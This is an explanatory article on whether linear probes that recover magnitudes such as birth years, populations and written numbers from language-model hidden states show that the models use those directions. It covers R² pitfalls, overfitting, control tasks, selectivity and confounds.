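# Do language models use the magnitude directions that probes find in them?

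## Quantities, probes and directions inside a language model

A large language model processes text as long lists of numbers. Researchers can often recover a quantity from those lists, such as the value of a number in the text, a person's birth year or a city's population, using a simple linear formula called a linear probe. When a probe fits well, people tend to conclude that the model "represents" the quantity. Concluding that the model also uses the quantity requires separate evidence, though people easily make that assumption.

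### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A model first splits its input into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). Each token becomes a vector, an ordered list of numbers, which the model's layers revise one after another. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. In Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters, a hidden state contains 5,120 numbers, so one can think of it as a point in a space of 5,120 dimensions.

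A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from the vectors of other tokens, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each token's vector on its own. Both parts add their result to the existing vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the hidden state h at layer ℓ as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ)),

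where h′(ℓ) is the vector after attention has made its addition. (They leave out a rescaling step.) Because the layers work by adding, whatever an early layer writes stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, a final step turns the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model's next token comes from those scores.

Attention lets a token's vector draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) asked Llama 2 13B questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" The hidden state at the end of "Popper" cannot reflect the word "born", which comes later. If a probe can recover 1902 from that state, the information was present before the question was complete.

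### Written numbers and numeric attributes

Popper's birth year is a numeric attribute, a quantity that belongs to a named person, place or thing. The question doesn't contain the year, so the model has to supply it from what it learned in training. But when a text contains a written number, such as "580" or "5.7 × 10²", the value is in the input, and a probe on the numeral's last token tests whether the model has turned a string of digits into something like a size.

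Researchers use much the same methods to study written numbers and quantities associated with people and places, and the results are easy to confuse. But different things could mislead a probe in each case. A longer numeral is usually a larger number, so a probe on written numbers could score well by detecting length. For people and places, a name can indicate a nationality or a period, which correlate with birth years and latitudes.

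### Fitting a linear probe

The method is about a decade old. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review, traces it to two studies from 2015 that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from fixed word vectors. The recipe has hardly changed since. One collects items for which the quantity is known, runs each through the model, and saves the hidden state at a chosen token and layer. The model itself stays as it is. One then fits

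y ≈ w·h + b,

where y is the quantity, h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights with one entry for each number in h, and b is a constant. The product w·h means: multiply each number in h by its weight and add up the results.

The weights also define a direction in the space of hidden states. Shifting h along w raises the probe's estimate, while shifting it perpendicular to w does not change the estimate. A magnitude direction is a direction along which the estimate of a quantity rises.

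Ordinary least squares chooses w and b to minimize the squared errors, but with hidden states it can easily overfit. Given 1,000 people and 5,120 weights, some choice of weights will generally match all 1,000 birth years exactly, and the same is true for 1,000 random numbers. Researchers therefore constrain the fit, mostly in one of two ways.

Ridge regression charges a price for large weights. It minimises

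Σ(y − w·h − b)² + λ‖w‖²,

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the price. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, fitted ridge probes to the coordinates of places and the dates of people, artworks and news headlines. They chose λ by cross-validation within the training data: leave an item out, fit on the rest, see how well the probe predicts the missing item, and keep the λ that does best over all items.

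Partial least squares (PLS), the method Heinzerling and Inui used, limits the number of directions instead. It finds the direction in which the hidden states vary most closely with the quantity, removes what that direction accounts for, and repeats the search on the remainder. After k rounds it has k directions, called components, and it predicts the quantity from the hidden state's positions along them. Principal component analysis (PCA) also yields a few directions, but it picks those in which the hidden states vary most, regardless of the quantity. Heinzerling and Inui needed between 2 and 17 PLS components for their best fits, which they contrast with the 50 to 100 PCA components in Gurnee and Tegmark's work. Some of that gap is to be expected, since PLS uses the quantity to choose its directions.

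However many components it has, a PLS fit is still a linear probe, as AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, point out. The predictions from the separate components add up to a single formula of the form w·h + b, with a single w. (Heinzerling and Inui loosely call the whole low-dimensional subspace a "direction", which can confuse a reader who expects one line.)

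### Held-out data, R² and logarithms

Neither kind of restraint guarantees that a probe has found anything general, so researchers score it on items that were not used to fit it. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, split 11,200 pairs of written numbers into three sets. They fitted probes on 8,000 pairs, used 1,600 to choose the layer with the best probe, and reported results on the last 1,600. The second set is needed because picking the best of about thirty layers is also a kind of fitting, and doing it on the test pairs would inflate the score.

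The usual score is R², the share of the quantity's variance that the probe predicts:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)².

Here ŷ is the probe's estimate for an item and ȳ is the average of the quantity. The numerator adds up the probe's squared errors. The denominator adds up the squared errors from guessing the average every time, without using the hidden states. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing the average scores 0, and a probe that does worse than that gets a negative score.

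Because the fit squares the errors, large quantities can dominate it. Suppose a probe overestimates every written number by 10 percent. The error is 5 for 50 and 90 million for 900 million, so a fit on the raw values would depend almost entirely on the largest numbers. Yuchi and colleagues, whose numbers ran from two to nine digits, therefore trained their probes to predict the base-2 logarithm of the number. On that scale, a 10 percent overestimate is an error of about 0.14 for a number of any size, so the fit depends on proportional errors. The same reasoning applies to attributes that span several orders of magnitude. *Revealing economic facts* (2025), a study of economic and demographic statistics in language models, takes logarithms of population and population density but not of life expectancy or average age.

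### Six attributes in Llama 2 13B

Heinzerling and Inui took six numeric properties that are common in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and sampled 1,000 popular entities for each. They counted an entity as popular if it was in the top tenth of a combined ranking by how well connected it is in Wikidata and how long its Wikipedia article is. They asked the model about each entity in English and saved the hidden state at the last token of the name, about 30 percent of the way through the layers. They chose this token and layer after a quick search on the smaller Llama 2 7B, using only birth year, and they say a fuller search would probably find better choices. Then they fitted PLS probes with varying numbers of components.

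| Attribute | Example question | Best R² | Components at best R² | Components for 95% of best R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | In what year was Nina Foch born? | 0.91 | 7 | 4 |
| Death year | In what year did Johannes R. Becher die? | 0.84 | 12 | 4 |
| Latitude | What is the latitude of Küsnacht? | 0.82 | 10 | 5 |
| Longitude | What is the longitude of Korean Empire? | 0.79 | 17 | 6 |
| Population | What is the population of Akhisar? | 0.79 | 5 | 4 |
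| Elevation | How high is Sondrio? | 0.43 | 3 | 2 |

Five of the six attributes have an R² of 0.79 or higher, and for birth year, seven components out of a possible 5,120 are enough to reach 0.91. The birth-year score peaks at seven components and then declines. It must therefore come from entities outside the fit, because an extra component can never lower R² on the entities used for fitting. When Heinzerling and Inui shuffled the answers among the entities, the same procedure found nothing predictive.

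Elevation had the lowest R² of the six quantities in all four models Heinzerling and Inui tried, from 0.23 in Falcon 7B to 0.43 in this one. They don't mention taking the logarithm of population, and their places range from the German town of Plön, with 8,914 people, to the Indian state of Tripura, with 3.7 million. If they fitted the raw numbers, a few very large places strongly influence the 0.79 for population.

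The y in these probes is the model's own answer. If Llama 2 13B had replied that Popper was born in 1905, the target for Popper would have been 1905. An R² of 0.91 therefore means that the hidden state at the name predicts the model's answer, but it doesn't directly measure whether that answer is true. The model's ignorance doesn't by itself explain the poor result for elevation either, because a probe can predict wrong answers as long as they follow a pattern in the hidden states.

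Gurnee and Tegmark instead used true dates and coordinates as the probes' targets, and got an R² of 0.80 for the death years of historical figures in the same model. That is close to the 0.84 in the table, but the two values measure different things for different sets of people.

### Four claims

"The model represents birth year" can mean at least four things, and an experiment may support one of them without touching the others.

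1. The quantity is decodable: a probe predicts it from hidden states on held-out items.
2. What the probe decodes is the quantity itself, and not a confound, meaning some other property that is correlated with it.
3. Changing the decoded quantity inside the model changes the output as predicted. If one shifts Popper's hidden state towards later birth years, the model gives a later year.
4. The output depends on the quantity. When the model runs undisturbed, it reaches its answer by way of the thing that the probe decodes.

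The table above is strong evidence of decodability for five attributes and weak evidence for elevation. It doesn't even rule out confounds. *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models* (2025) extends Heinzerling and Inui's data to 402 people whose birth year, death year and start of working life are all recorded. The three are strongly correlated, and each can be predicted from a probe for another. A direction labelled "birth year" might equally be a direction for the period in which a person was active.

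The gap between decodability and dependence is wider. Anyone can read the date of posting off a letter's postmark, but the carrier delivers by the address, so altering the postmark would not change where the letter arrives. Similarly, a hidden state can carry a quantity that earlier layers wrote and that stays in the sum, though nothing downstream needs to respond to it. Barez and colleagues call this "leftover" information, and they count "the model uses P" among the conclusions that probing alone cannot support.

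Heinzerling and Inui's probe predicts the model's own answer rather than a fact about the world, but its success still doesn't show that the model uses the direction the probe finds. The name "Karl Popper" shapes both the hidden state and the answer, so the probe can predict the answer from the hidden state even if the model reaches it another way. Heinzerling and Inui acknowledge that the properties might be encoded without affecting the output, so they also edited the hidden states and observed the model's output.

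Testing whether a model uses a direction requires changing the model's internal state along that direction. Lincroft and colleagues divide the field's techniques into those that only read the internal state and those that modify it and measure the effect on the output. Claims 3 and 4 both need the second kind of experiment, but they are different claims. A model might respond in an orderly way when an experimenter shifts its state along a direction, perhaps by much more than ever occurs in normal running, and still produce its ordinary answers without using that direction.

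## What a high R² measures

The usual evidence that a quantity is decodable is a probe's R² on held-out data, which is hard to interpret on its own. With errors of the same size, a probe can score 0.99 on test items whose values vary widely and close to 0 on items whose values vary little. A probe with enough weights can also score 1 on its training items, regardless of what the hidden states contain.

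### The spread of the test values

R² measures the squared errors relative to the variance of the test values, so testing on a wider range of values raises R² even if the errors stay the same.

Suppose a probe predicts the base-10 logarithm of a written number, and the test values are spread evenly on that scale over L orders of magnitude. The variance of the logarithms is then L²/12, which is 0.75 for three orders of magnitude, such as 1 to 1,000. At an R² of 0.99, the mean squared error is 1 percent of the variance, or 0.0075, so the typical error is about 0.087 on the log scale. This means the predicted number is typically off by a factor of 10^0.087, or about 1.22. Over six orders of magnitude, the variance is 3, and the same R² gives a typical error factor of about 1.49.

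| Range of the test values | Error factor at R² = 0.9 | At R² = 0.99 | At R² = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 order of magnitude | 1.23 | 1.07 | 1.02 |
| 3 orders | 1.88 | 1.22 | 1.07 |
| 6 orders | 3.53 | 1.49 | 1.13 |
| 9 orders | 6.63 | 1.82 | 1.21 |

The same probe can also get a different R² when tested on a different range of numbers. A probe that is typically off by a factor of 1.22 scores 0.99 on numbers from 1 to 1,000 and 0.91 on numbers from 100 to 1,000. It scores about 0.01 on numbers from 100 to 200, because its errors there are nearly as large as the differences between the numbers.

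Statisticians and chemists have warned for years that R² can rise when the data cover a wider range, even if the errors stay the same size. In *Beware of R2*, Alexander, Tropsha and Winkler (2015) raised R² from 0.49 to 0.79 by adding points at the ends of a data set, with errors identical to those already there. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University (2015) advise against comparing R² across data sets, or between a quantity and its logarithm. The second warning matters for probes because some researchers fit raw values and others fit logarithms. If the probe in the table that covers six orders of magnitude has normally distributed errors on the log scale, its R² drops from 0.99 to about 0.76 when the same predictions are scored as raw numbers.

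Two studies of birth years show how differences in spread can complicate comparisons of R². Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, used Heinzerling and Inui's data but kept only people born from 1900 to 1999. Their ridge probe on Llama 2 7B reached a held-out R² of about 0.72, while Heinzerling and Inui reported 0.91 for Llama 2 13B. If the births were spread evenly across the century, their standard deviation would be 29 years, and an R² of 0.72 would mean a typical error of about 15 years. The same error would give an R² of 0.91 in a sample with a standard deviation of 51 years. A gap of this size therefore doesn't have to mean a worse probe, though spread may not be the actual reason for it, since the two studies also differ in model, layer and target.

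A probe can have an excellent R² and still make errors that matter if the numbers span a wide enough range. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, probed numbers of 2 to 10 digits in addition problems. They found very high R² at every layer of three models, yet at every layer fewer than half of the probe's estimates were within 1 percent of the true number. Both results can hold because, over nine orders of magnitude, a probe with bell-shaped errors needs an R² of about 0.99999 to get half of its estimates that close.

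### More weights than values

A probe with more weights than training items can generally match any targets exactly, even random ones. With 26 items and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, the probe has 4,096 weights and a constant but only 26 equations to satisfy, so the exact solutions form a family with 4,071 dimensions. These solutions all give the same predictions for the 26 training items, but their predictions for other items can differ.

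This happened in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026). Cacioli put each of 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000 into five short sentences, averaged the hidden states over the sentences, and fitted a ridge probe to the logarithm of the number. R² was 1.0 at every layer. A ridge penalty discourages an exact fit, but a mild one still allows a fit that rounds to 1. The fit was supposed to help choose a layer for a later experiment, but it couldn't because every layer had the same R².

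Cacioli reported the problem and also checked the direction with PCA, requiring the first principal component of the 26 averaged states to correlate with the logarithm of the number at above 0.80. This test is much harder to pass by accident because PCA doesn't use the target. Passing it supports the view that magnitude is a prominent feature of those hidden states but, as Cacioli acknowledges, doesn't single out one magnitude direction.

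A probe that fits its training data exactly may still be useful. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019) studies when a regression that matches every training example, including the noise, can predict new ones well. But the training R² is 1 whether or not the regression predicts new examples well. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) warned that a probe's measurements become meaningless once it can fit random labels.

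Having more items than weights reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. When ordinary least squares fits p weights to n items whose targets are random noise, the expected training R² is p/(n − 1). Emneby and colleagues trained on 6,400 of their 8,000 people, so an unpenalised probe with 4,096 weights would have had a training R² of about 0.64 even if the birth years were random. With the real birth years, their unpenalised probe had an R² of roughly 0.95 in training and 0.62 on held-out people. The ridge probe's R² fell only from 0.73 to 0.72.

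Emneby and colleagues trace the drop to directions in which the hidden states barely vary. Write the hidden states in terms of their principal components. The probe's weight on each component is then

weight = covariance with the target / (variance along the component + λ/n),

where λ is the ridge penalty. In a finite sample, even an irrelevant component has a small covariance with the target by chance. Without a penalty, the probe divides that accidental covariance by a variance close to zero, and the weight becomes very large. The term λ/n keeps the divisor away from zero. A held-out test exposes these accidental weights because the accidents don't repeat in a new sample.

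### Test items that resemble the training items

Cacioli's five sentences produced nearly the same hidden state for a given number, with agreement between sentences of 0.95 to 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The 130 combinations of sentence and number therefore held little more information about magnitude than the 26 numbers did. If a probe were fitted on four of the sentences and tested on the fifth, every test number would already have appeared four times in its training data. The probe could reach an R² close to 1 by acting as a lookup table with one entry per number, even if nothing in the hidden states put the numbers in order of size.

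Bigger data sets can have the same weakness for short numbers. Zhu and colleagues generated 1,000 addition problems for each digit length and kept a tenth of all problems for testing. There are only 90 two-digit numbers, so almost every one in the test problems will also occur in the training problems, while ten-digit numbers will almost never repeat. To test whether a probe has learned an ordering, researchers should hold out values. They could, for example, fit the probe on everything except the numbers from 40 to 49 and check whether its estimates for those numbers fall between its estimates for 39 and 50.

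Even that split doesn't control for features that all the items share or that vary with the target throughout the data. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) shows this problem in a study of reasoning rather than numbers. It trained probes to tell from a model's hidden states whether the model was doing deductive, inductive or abductive reasoning. At the best layer, the probes reached 100 percent cross-validated accuracy (permutation test, p < 0.0002). But the three kinds of task also came in different formats, and format entirely explained the separation. Cross-validation could not have revealed this, because format and label were linked in the same way in the held-out items as in the training items.

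### From one notation to another

Yuchi and colleagues ran one of the few tests of whether a magnitude probe still works when the number format changes. They used synthetic questions about which of two numbers is larger, with one number in ordinary digits and the other in scientific notation, such as 580 and 5.7 × 10². They fitted ridge probes to Mistral-7B's hidden state at the last token of each numeral. The best probe trained and tested on both notations together had an R² above 0.998 and a median error of 2.3 percent.

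A probe trained only on ordinary digits had an R² of 0.56 when tested on scientific notation, and one trained only on scientific notation had an R² of 0.34 on ordinary digits. Every length from two to nine digits was equally common, so the variance of the numbers' base-10 logarithms was about 5.3. If these are true values of R², the predictions were typically off by factors of about 34 and 75, too far for most people to say that the probes were reading off a number's size.

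The true errors could be even larger, because Yuchi and colleagues treat R² as equal to the squared correlation between estimates and true values. This is correct for ordinary least squares on its own training data but not for new data. Alexander and colleagues point out that a constant offset or a wrong scale doesn't lower the correlation, and in one of their examples the squared correlation is 1 while R² is −1.28. A probe that put every scientific numeral 100 times too high would have a squared correlation of 1 here but an R² of only about 0.25. One might expect an offset of that kind when a probe is applied to an unfamiliar notation.

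The mixed probe could succeed even if the model has no common scale for the two notations. Suppose that hidden states for ordinary numerals vary with size along one direction, a, and those for scientific numerals vary along a perpendicular direction, b. A probe with weights a + b then predicts size correctly in both notations, because the b part of its output doesn't change with size for ordinary numerals, and the a part doesn't for scientific ones. Hidden states with 4,096 dimensions have plenty of room for two such directions. The probe's success is therefore compatible both with this arrangement and with a single shared direction that single-notation training fails to find.

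Testing a probe on a notation it wasn't fitted to can help separate these cases. A random split changes the numbers but keeps the notation, wording and prompt position fixed, so the probe may rely on any of those three. A probe that works in a new notation must be using something the two notations share. Failure to transfer is less informative, because the probe may have missed a direction that the notations do share. Yuchi and colleagues describe their single-notation probes as underdetermined because many weightings fit ordinary numerals about equally well, and the training data give no reason to prefer one that also works for scientific notation. The results of 0.56 and 0.34 are therefore compatible with a shared direction. A better test would be to train on both notations and try a third, such as numbers written as words. Cacioli planned to compare "forty-seven" with "47" but didn't run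 that check.

Yuchi and colleagues also trained and tested probes on numerals in scientific papers, where R² was 0.51 and the median error was 19 percent. They suggest that numbers play many roles in papers and that the model may encode them in different subspaces, which a single linear probe can't capture. The small training set may also have weakened the fit, since it had 4,000 samples, slightly fewer than the probe's 4,096 weights.

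R² depends on the spread of the data, so the scores of 0.51 and 0.998, which come from data sets with different spreads, are not directly comparable. The probe that scored 0.51 looks more useful when judged by its median error of 19 percent. If errors were normally distributed, a probe that scored 0.99 over six orders of magnitude would have a larger median error, about 31 percent. The median also does not depend on how wrong the worst estimates are, while R² squares every error, so a minority of badly misread numerals could account for much of the low score.

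Despite its high synthetic R², the probe is unreliable for comparing numbers that are close together. Yuchi and colleagues used the probe to estimate both numbers in a question and checked whether the larger number got the larger estimate. Across the models they studied, accuracy began to fall once the numbers were within a factor of two of each other, and it was no better than chance when they were within about 15 percent. Both numbers in a pair had the same number of digits, so the probe had to resolve differences within one order of magnitude. Those differences make up only 1 to 2 percent of the variance in the data, so a probe could miss them completely and still have an R² of 0.98.

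It is still odd that a probe with a median error of 2.3 percent cannot rank numbers that differ by 10 percent. Part of the reason may be that the 2.3 percent comes from one model on whole numbers, while the comparison results cover several models and include decimals. Small systematic differences between the notations would also cause ranking errors, because every pair contains one numeral in each notation.

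### What to report with R²

A reader can interpret an R² only if the report also gives the range and standard deviation of the test values, on the scale the probe was fitted to. It also helps to know how much of the variance a crude grouping, such as a person's century or a city's country, would explain by itself.

Papers should report the error in natural units, such as years, metres or a percentage. They should preferably give both the median and the root mean square error, since a large gap between the two suggests that a few estimates are very bad. Alexander and colleagues recommend computing R² on test data directly from the errors and reporting any squared correlation separately under its own name.

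A paper that reports a probe's R² should give the number of distinct values in the dataset alongside the number of the probe's weights, because 8,000 sentences may contain 8,000 different numbers or only 26. It should also state whether the same values, people or places occur in both the training and test sets.

Finally, the report should state how the test data differed from the training data. If only the numbers differed, the R² applies only to that template and notation. Yuchi and colleagues write that in retrospect they should have varied their prompts. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) used hidden states from about 700,000 natural-language contexts in eight data sets, because probes for monitoring a model must work on ordinary text. Varied training data makes a probe less likely to depend on one template, but showing that it doesn't still requires a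 test on a context or notation left out of training.

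## Control tasks and selectivity

One way to detect a probe that has memorised its training items is to hold values out of training. Another is to train the probe on random answers and measure how well it predicts them. Hidden states contain no information about random answers, so any success must come from memorising. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced this check and called it a "control task". It was designed for grammar, and it works quite differently on birth years or populations.

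### Random tags for words

Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a 2018 language model built on recurrent networks. The real task was to predict a word's part of speech, one of 45 tags, from its vector in a sentence. For the control task, they assigned each distinct word a random tag, with each tag about as common as in real text, and used that tag for every occurrence of the word. If "dog" was assigned "adverb", it counted as an adverb in every training and test sentence.

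ELMo cannot have learned these tags, because Hewitt and Liang made them up afterwards. To get them right, a probe has to work out which word a vector belongs to and remember the tag that went with it in training. Hewitt and Liang trained the same kind of probe on both tasks and defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
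|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP and the linear probe score almost the same on the real tags, at 97.3 and 97.2 percent. But the MLP's score is weaker evidence about ELMo, because the MLP can memorise random tags for most of the vocabulary. The linear probe also memorised more than one might expect, since it had a separate set of 1,024 weights for each of the 45 tags. A linear probe for a single quantity has only one set.

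### Random values for numbers and people

To adapt the control to a quantity, one shuffles the true values among the distinct numbers, people or places in the data, which keeps the spread of the values the same. One then fits the same regression to the shuffled values, with the same layer and penalty, and subtracts the resulting R² from the R² for the true values.

The maximum control score depends on the overlap between training and test items. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) point out that the best strategy for random tags is pure memorisation, which means giving the remembered tag for a familiar word and guessing the most common tag for a new one. For quantities, the equivalent strategy gives the remembered value for a familiar item and the average for a new one. Familiar items then add no error and new items add the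 full variance, so the highest expected control R² is about the share of test items that also occur in training.

If the same written numbers recur in training and test sentences, that ceiling is 1, and the control score is informative. A probe with 4,096 weights can generally match any random values for the 900 three-digit numbers. It can't match random values for all 9,000 four-digit numbers, but without a penalty it would still reach an R² of about 4,096/8,999, or 0.46, if a number's hidden state hardly changed from sentence to sentence. A real R² of 0.99 would then be well beyond what memorising could achieve. With Cacioli's 26 numbers, by contrast, a probe tested on a new sentence would probably score close to 1 on random values too, so a high real score would be no evidence of an ordering. (It wouldn't rule one out, either, since a probe that could memorise may still be using a real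 ordering.)

If the test items are all new, the ceiling is 0. Suppose a probe trains on 800 people with shuffled birth years and then has to predict the shuffled birth years of 200 others. Nothing it saw in training bears on them. Its expected score is

control R² ≈ −(average squared distance of its guesses from the mean) / (variance of the values),

which is zero if it always guesses the mean and negative otherwise. This is true whatever the hidden states contain and however well the probe can memorise.

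*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports such a case. Its control probe could not predict labels for words absent from training, and on tasks about the statistics of neighbouring words, selectivity was higher than the real probe's score. On two grammatical tasks, selectivity was negative at every stage of the model's training, because a word's identity was easier to read from the hidden states than the true label.

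Overfitting can make a probe's control score negative, and subtracting a negative score raises the probe's selectivity. Emneby and colleagues trained two birth-year probes with 4,096 weights each, one unpenalised and one ridge, on data from 6,400 people. If the hidden states were normally distributed, the unpenalised probe would have a control R² of about −1.8 on shuffled birth years. The ridge probe barely overfits, so its control score would be close to 0.

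| Birth-year probe | Held-out R² | Expected control R² | Selectivity | Error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised | 0.62 | −1.8 | 2.4 | 0.86 |
| Ridge | 0.72 | about 0 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The worse probe has more than three times the selectivity.

The last column is a measure from Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, who probed five language models and a set of static embeddings for the coordinates and populations of 3,527 cities and 249 countries and territories. They shuffled the targets ten times, averaged the control error, and computed

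error reduction = 1 − (error on the real task / error on the control task).

*Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025) uses the same ratio for its regression tasks and calls it selectivity. When the error is the mean squared error, the ratio equals 1 − (1 − real R²)/(1 − control R²). If the control probe always predicts the mean, this is the real probe's ordinary R². If the control probe does worse than that, the ratio is higher than the real probe's R² and overstates how well that probe does.

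This seems to have happened to Liétard and colleagues. Their linear probe for country populations had its highest error reduction, 0.372, on GPT-2, even though its actual error was also the largest of the six models. They put this down to GPT-2's unusually high control error. Large errors can also remain after a sizeable error reduction. Their linear probes for city coordinates had error reductions between 0.36 and 0.56, but the coordinate probes were generally off by an average of 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres.

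A near-zero control score on new items is still a useful check on the procedure. If shuffled values gave a clearly positive R², some items may have appeared in both the training and test sets, or the researcher may have tried so many layers and settings that one fitted the test set by luck.

### Confounds survive shuffling

In addition to shuffling the answers, Heinzerling and Inui ran a second control that replaced the hidden states with random vectors, and it found nothing predictive either. Both controls remove the link between hidden states and answers, so both have to fail on entities that weren't used to fit the probe, whatever the real probe picks up. The results therefore make luck or a faulty procedure an unlikely explanation for the R² of 0.91 for birth year, but they don't show what the probe was reading.

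Shuffling breaks the quantity's links to the hidden states and to all its confounds at the same time. In Yuchi and colleagues' synthetic numbers, digit count alone explains about 98 percent of the variance in the logarithms. A probe that detected only digit count would have a real R² of about 0.98 and a control R² of about 0 on new numbers, and thus a selectivity of about 0.98. Heinzerling and Inui mention that the northern hemisphere has more people and that higher places tend to have smaller populations. A latitude probe that relied on population would also pass a shuffle test.

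Many researchers infer more from selectivity than this. Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity indicates that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property", and *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* treats strong selectivity as a sign of information rather than surface correlations. The length-detecting probe shows that neither inference is safe for quantities.

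The argument for skipping the control has the same gap. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, argues that control tasks don't apply to its probe because a token's identity alone gives no basis for the answer. That may well rule out memorising, but longer words tend to contain more of any given letter, so a probe for letter counts might still use word length.

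An untrained model is a more demanding baseline than random vectors. Researchers give the same architecture random weights, run the same text through it and fit the same probe. The hidden states still depend on the input, so the probe can pick up anything that is easy to read from the tokens, which for a written number may include its length. If a magnitude probe did as well on the untrained model as on the trained one, its success would not depend on what the trained model had learned. This baseline can't reveal confounds that a model learns in training, such as an association between a name and a historical period.

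Probe accuracy also depends on how much of the model one randomises. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors and put an untrained network on top, so their comparison isolates what the trained layers add to the word vectors. A linear probe still got 96.3 percent of the real tags right, against 97.2 percent for ELMo's trained first layer. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, reset all the weights of GPT-2, so their comparison covers everything the model learned. Their linear probe's accuracy on parts of speech fell from 89.6 to 38.8 percent.

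### Is the information there anyway?

Hewitt and Liang used control tasks to ask whether a successful probe reveals what a representation encodes or has merely learned the task itself. Pimentel and colleagues raised a more basic objection to the question itself, which they called a false dichotomy.

They measure what a hidden state R reveals about a property T by the mutual information,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

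where H(T) is the uncertainty about T in bits and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows R. A model computes its hidden states from the text, and computation can't add information about T. It doesn't lose any either, provided that different texts always lead to different hidden states, which is a mild assumption for vectors of real numbers. The hidden states for a text therefore hold exactly as much information about T as the text does. This applies to every property and, under the same assumption, to untrained models as well.

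The conclusion is hardly surprising for written numbers, since the digits "580" determine the value. It sounds odder for people, because nobody could work out Karl Popper's birth year from the spelling of his name. But the name identifies one man and so fixes the year, which means that a table of names and years would count as a perfect probe.

The theorem is correct, but it concerns perfect probes, and real probes learn from a limited number of examples. A probe fitted on 1,000 people cannot have memorized anyone else's birth year. If it predicts birth years for new people, the hidden states must be arranged so that a rule learned on some people carries over to others. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that a model may make information easier to extract, and they urge researchers to define ease of extraction properly. Heinzerling and Inui accept the point and use "encoded" to mean only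 that a property is easy to extract.

Pimentel and colleagues also ask why a good probe should be bad at memorising, given that memory is part of knowing a language. For numeric attributes, the model's memory has to be distinguished from the probe's. A model that gives Popper's birth year has presumably memorised it, and the researcher hopes to detect that memory. A control task penalises only the probe's memorisation of its own training answers, which is not evidence about the model.

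As an alternative to random labels, Pimentel and colleagues propose a control function, which reduces a representation to something simpler, such as the identity of the word. The gain is how much more information the full representation has about the property being probed than the simpler one does. They tested multilingual BERT, a language model from Google. For parts of speech, it gave higher estimates than fixed word vectors in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, the gain was at most 12 percent.

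Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended Hewitt and Liang's distinction. They split a probe's average loss into parts:

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + (the probe's shortfall from the best possible predictor).

Zhu and Rudzicz argue that a probe's loss can be low because the hidden states are informative or because the probe's predictions are close to the best those states allow. They identify these with the two sides of Hewitt and Liang's question, which is whether the representation encodes the property or the probe has learned the task. They also argue that control tasks and control functions have nearly the same error when used to choose a probe, and Belinkov calls the two criteria almost equivalent.

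The evidence that the two criteria are equivalent is weak. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between them was 0.09 to 0.16, depending on the language. Zhu and Rudzicz count this as agreement because switching between accuracy and loss within a single criterion gives correlations that are just as low. Their derivation also assumes that the random labels are independent of the hidden states. Hewitt and Liang's random tags violate this assumption because the word determines its tag, and a linear probe recovered 71 percent of the tags.

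A related problem is that control accuracy depends on the model as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise. Li and colleagues tested probes on random tags, using trained and untrained versions of GPT-2. The linear probe got 48.8 percent of the tags right on the trained model and 35.8 percent on the untrained one, and an MLP got 69.6 and 45.7 percent. A probe has to identify a word before it can recall the word's tag, and words are easier to identify from some hidden states than from others.

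This complicates comparisons between layers. In Hewitt and Liang's data, part-of-speech accuracy was slightly lower on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6 against 97.2 percent), yet selectivity was higher (31.4 against 26.0). The second layer may just make words harder to identify, so its higher selectivity doesn't show that it represents parts of speech better. Similarly, a magnitude probe's selectivity could rise from one layer to the next because individual numbers became harder to tell apart, with no change in how well the hidden states reflect size.

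### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how easily a probe can extract labels from hidden states. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. In one version, she sends the first 0.1 percent of the labels without using a probe. They both then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next portion. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the labels. The total message is short if the probe predicts well after training on few examples.

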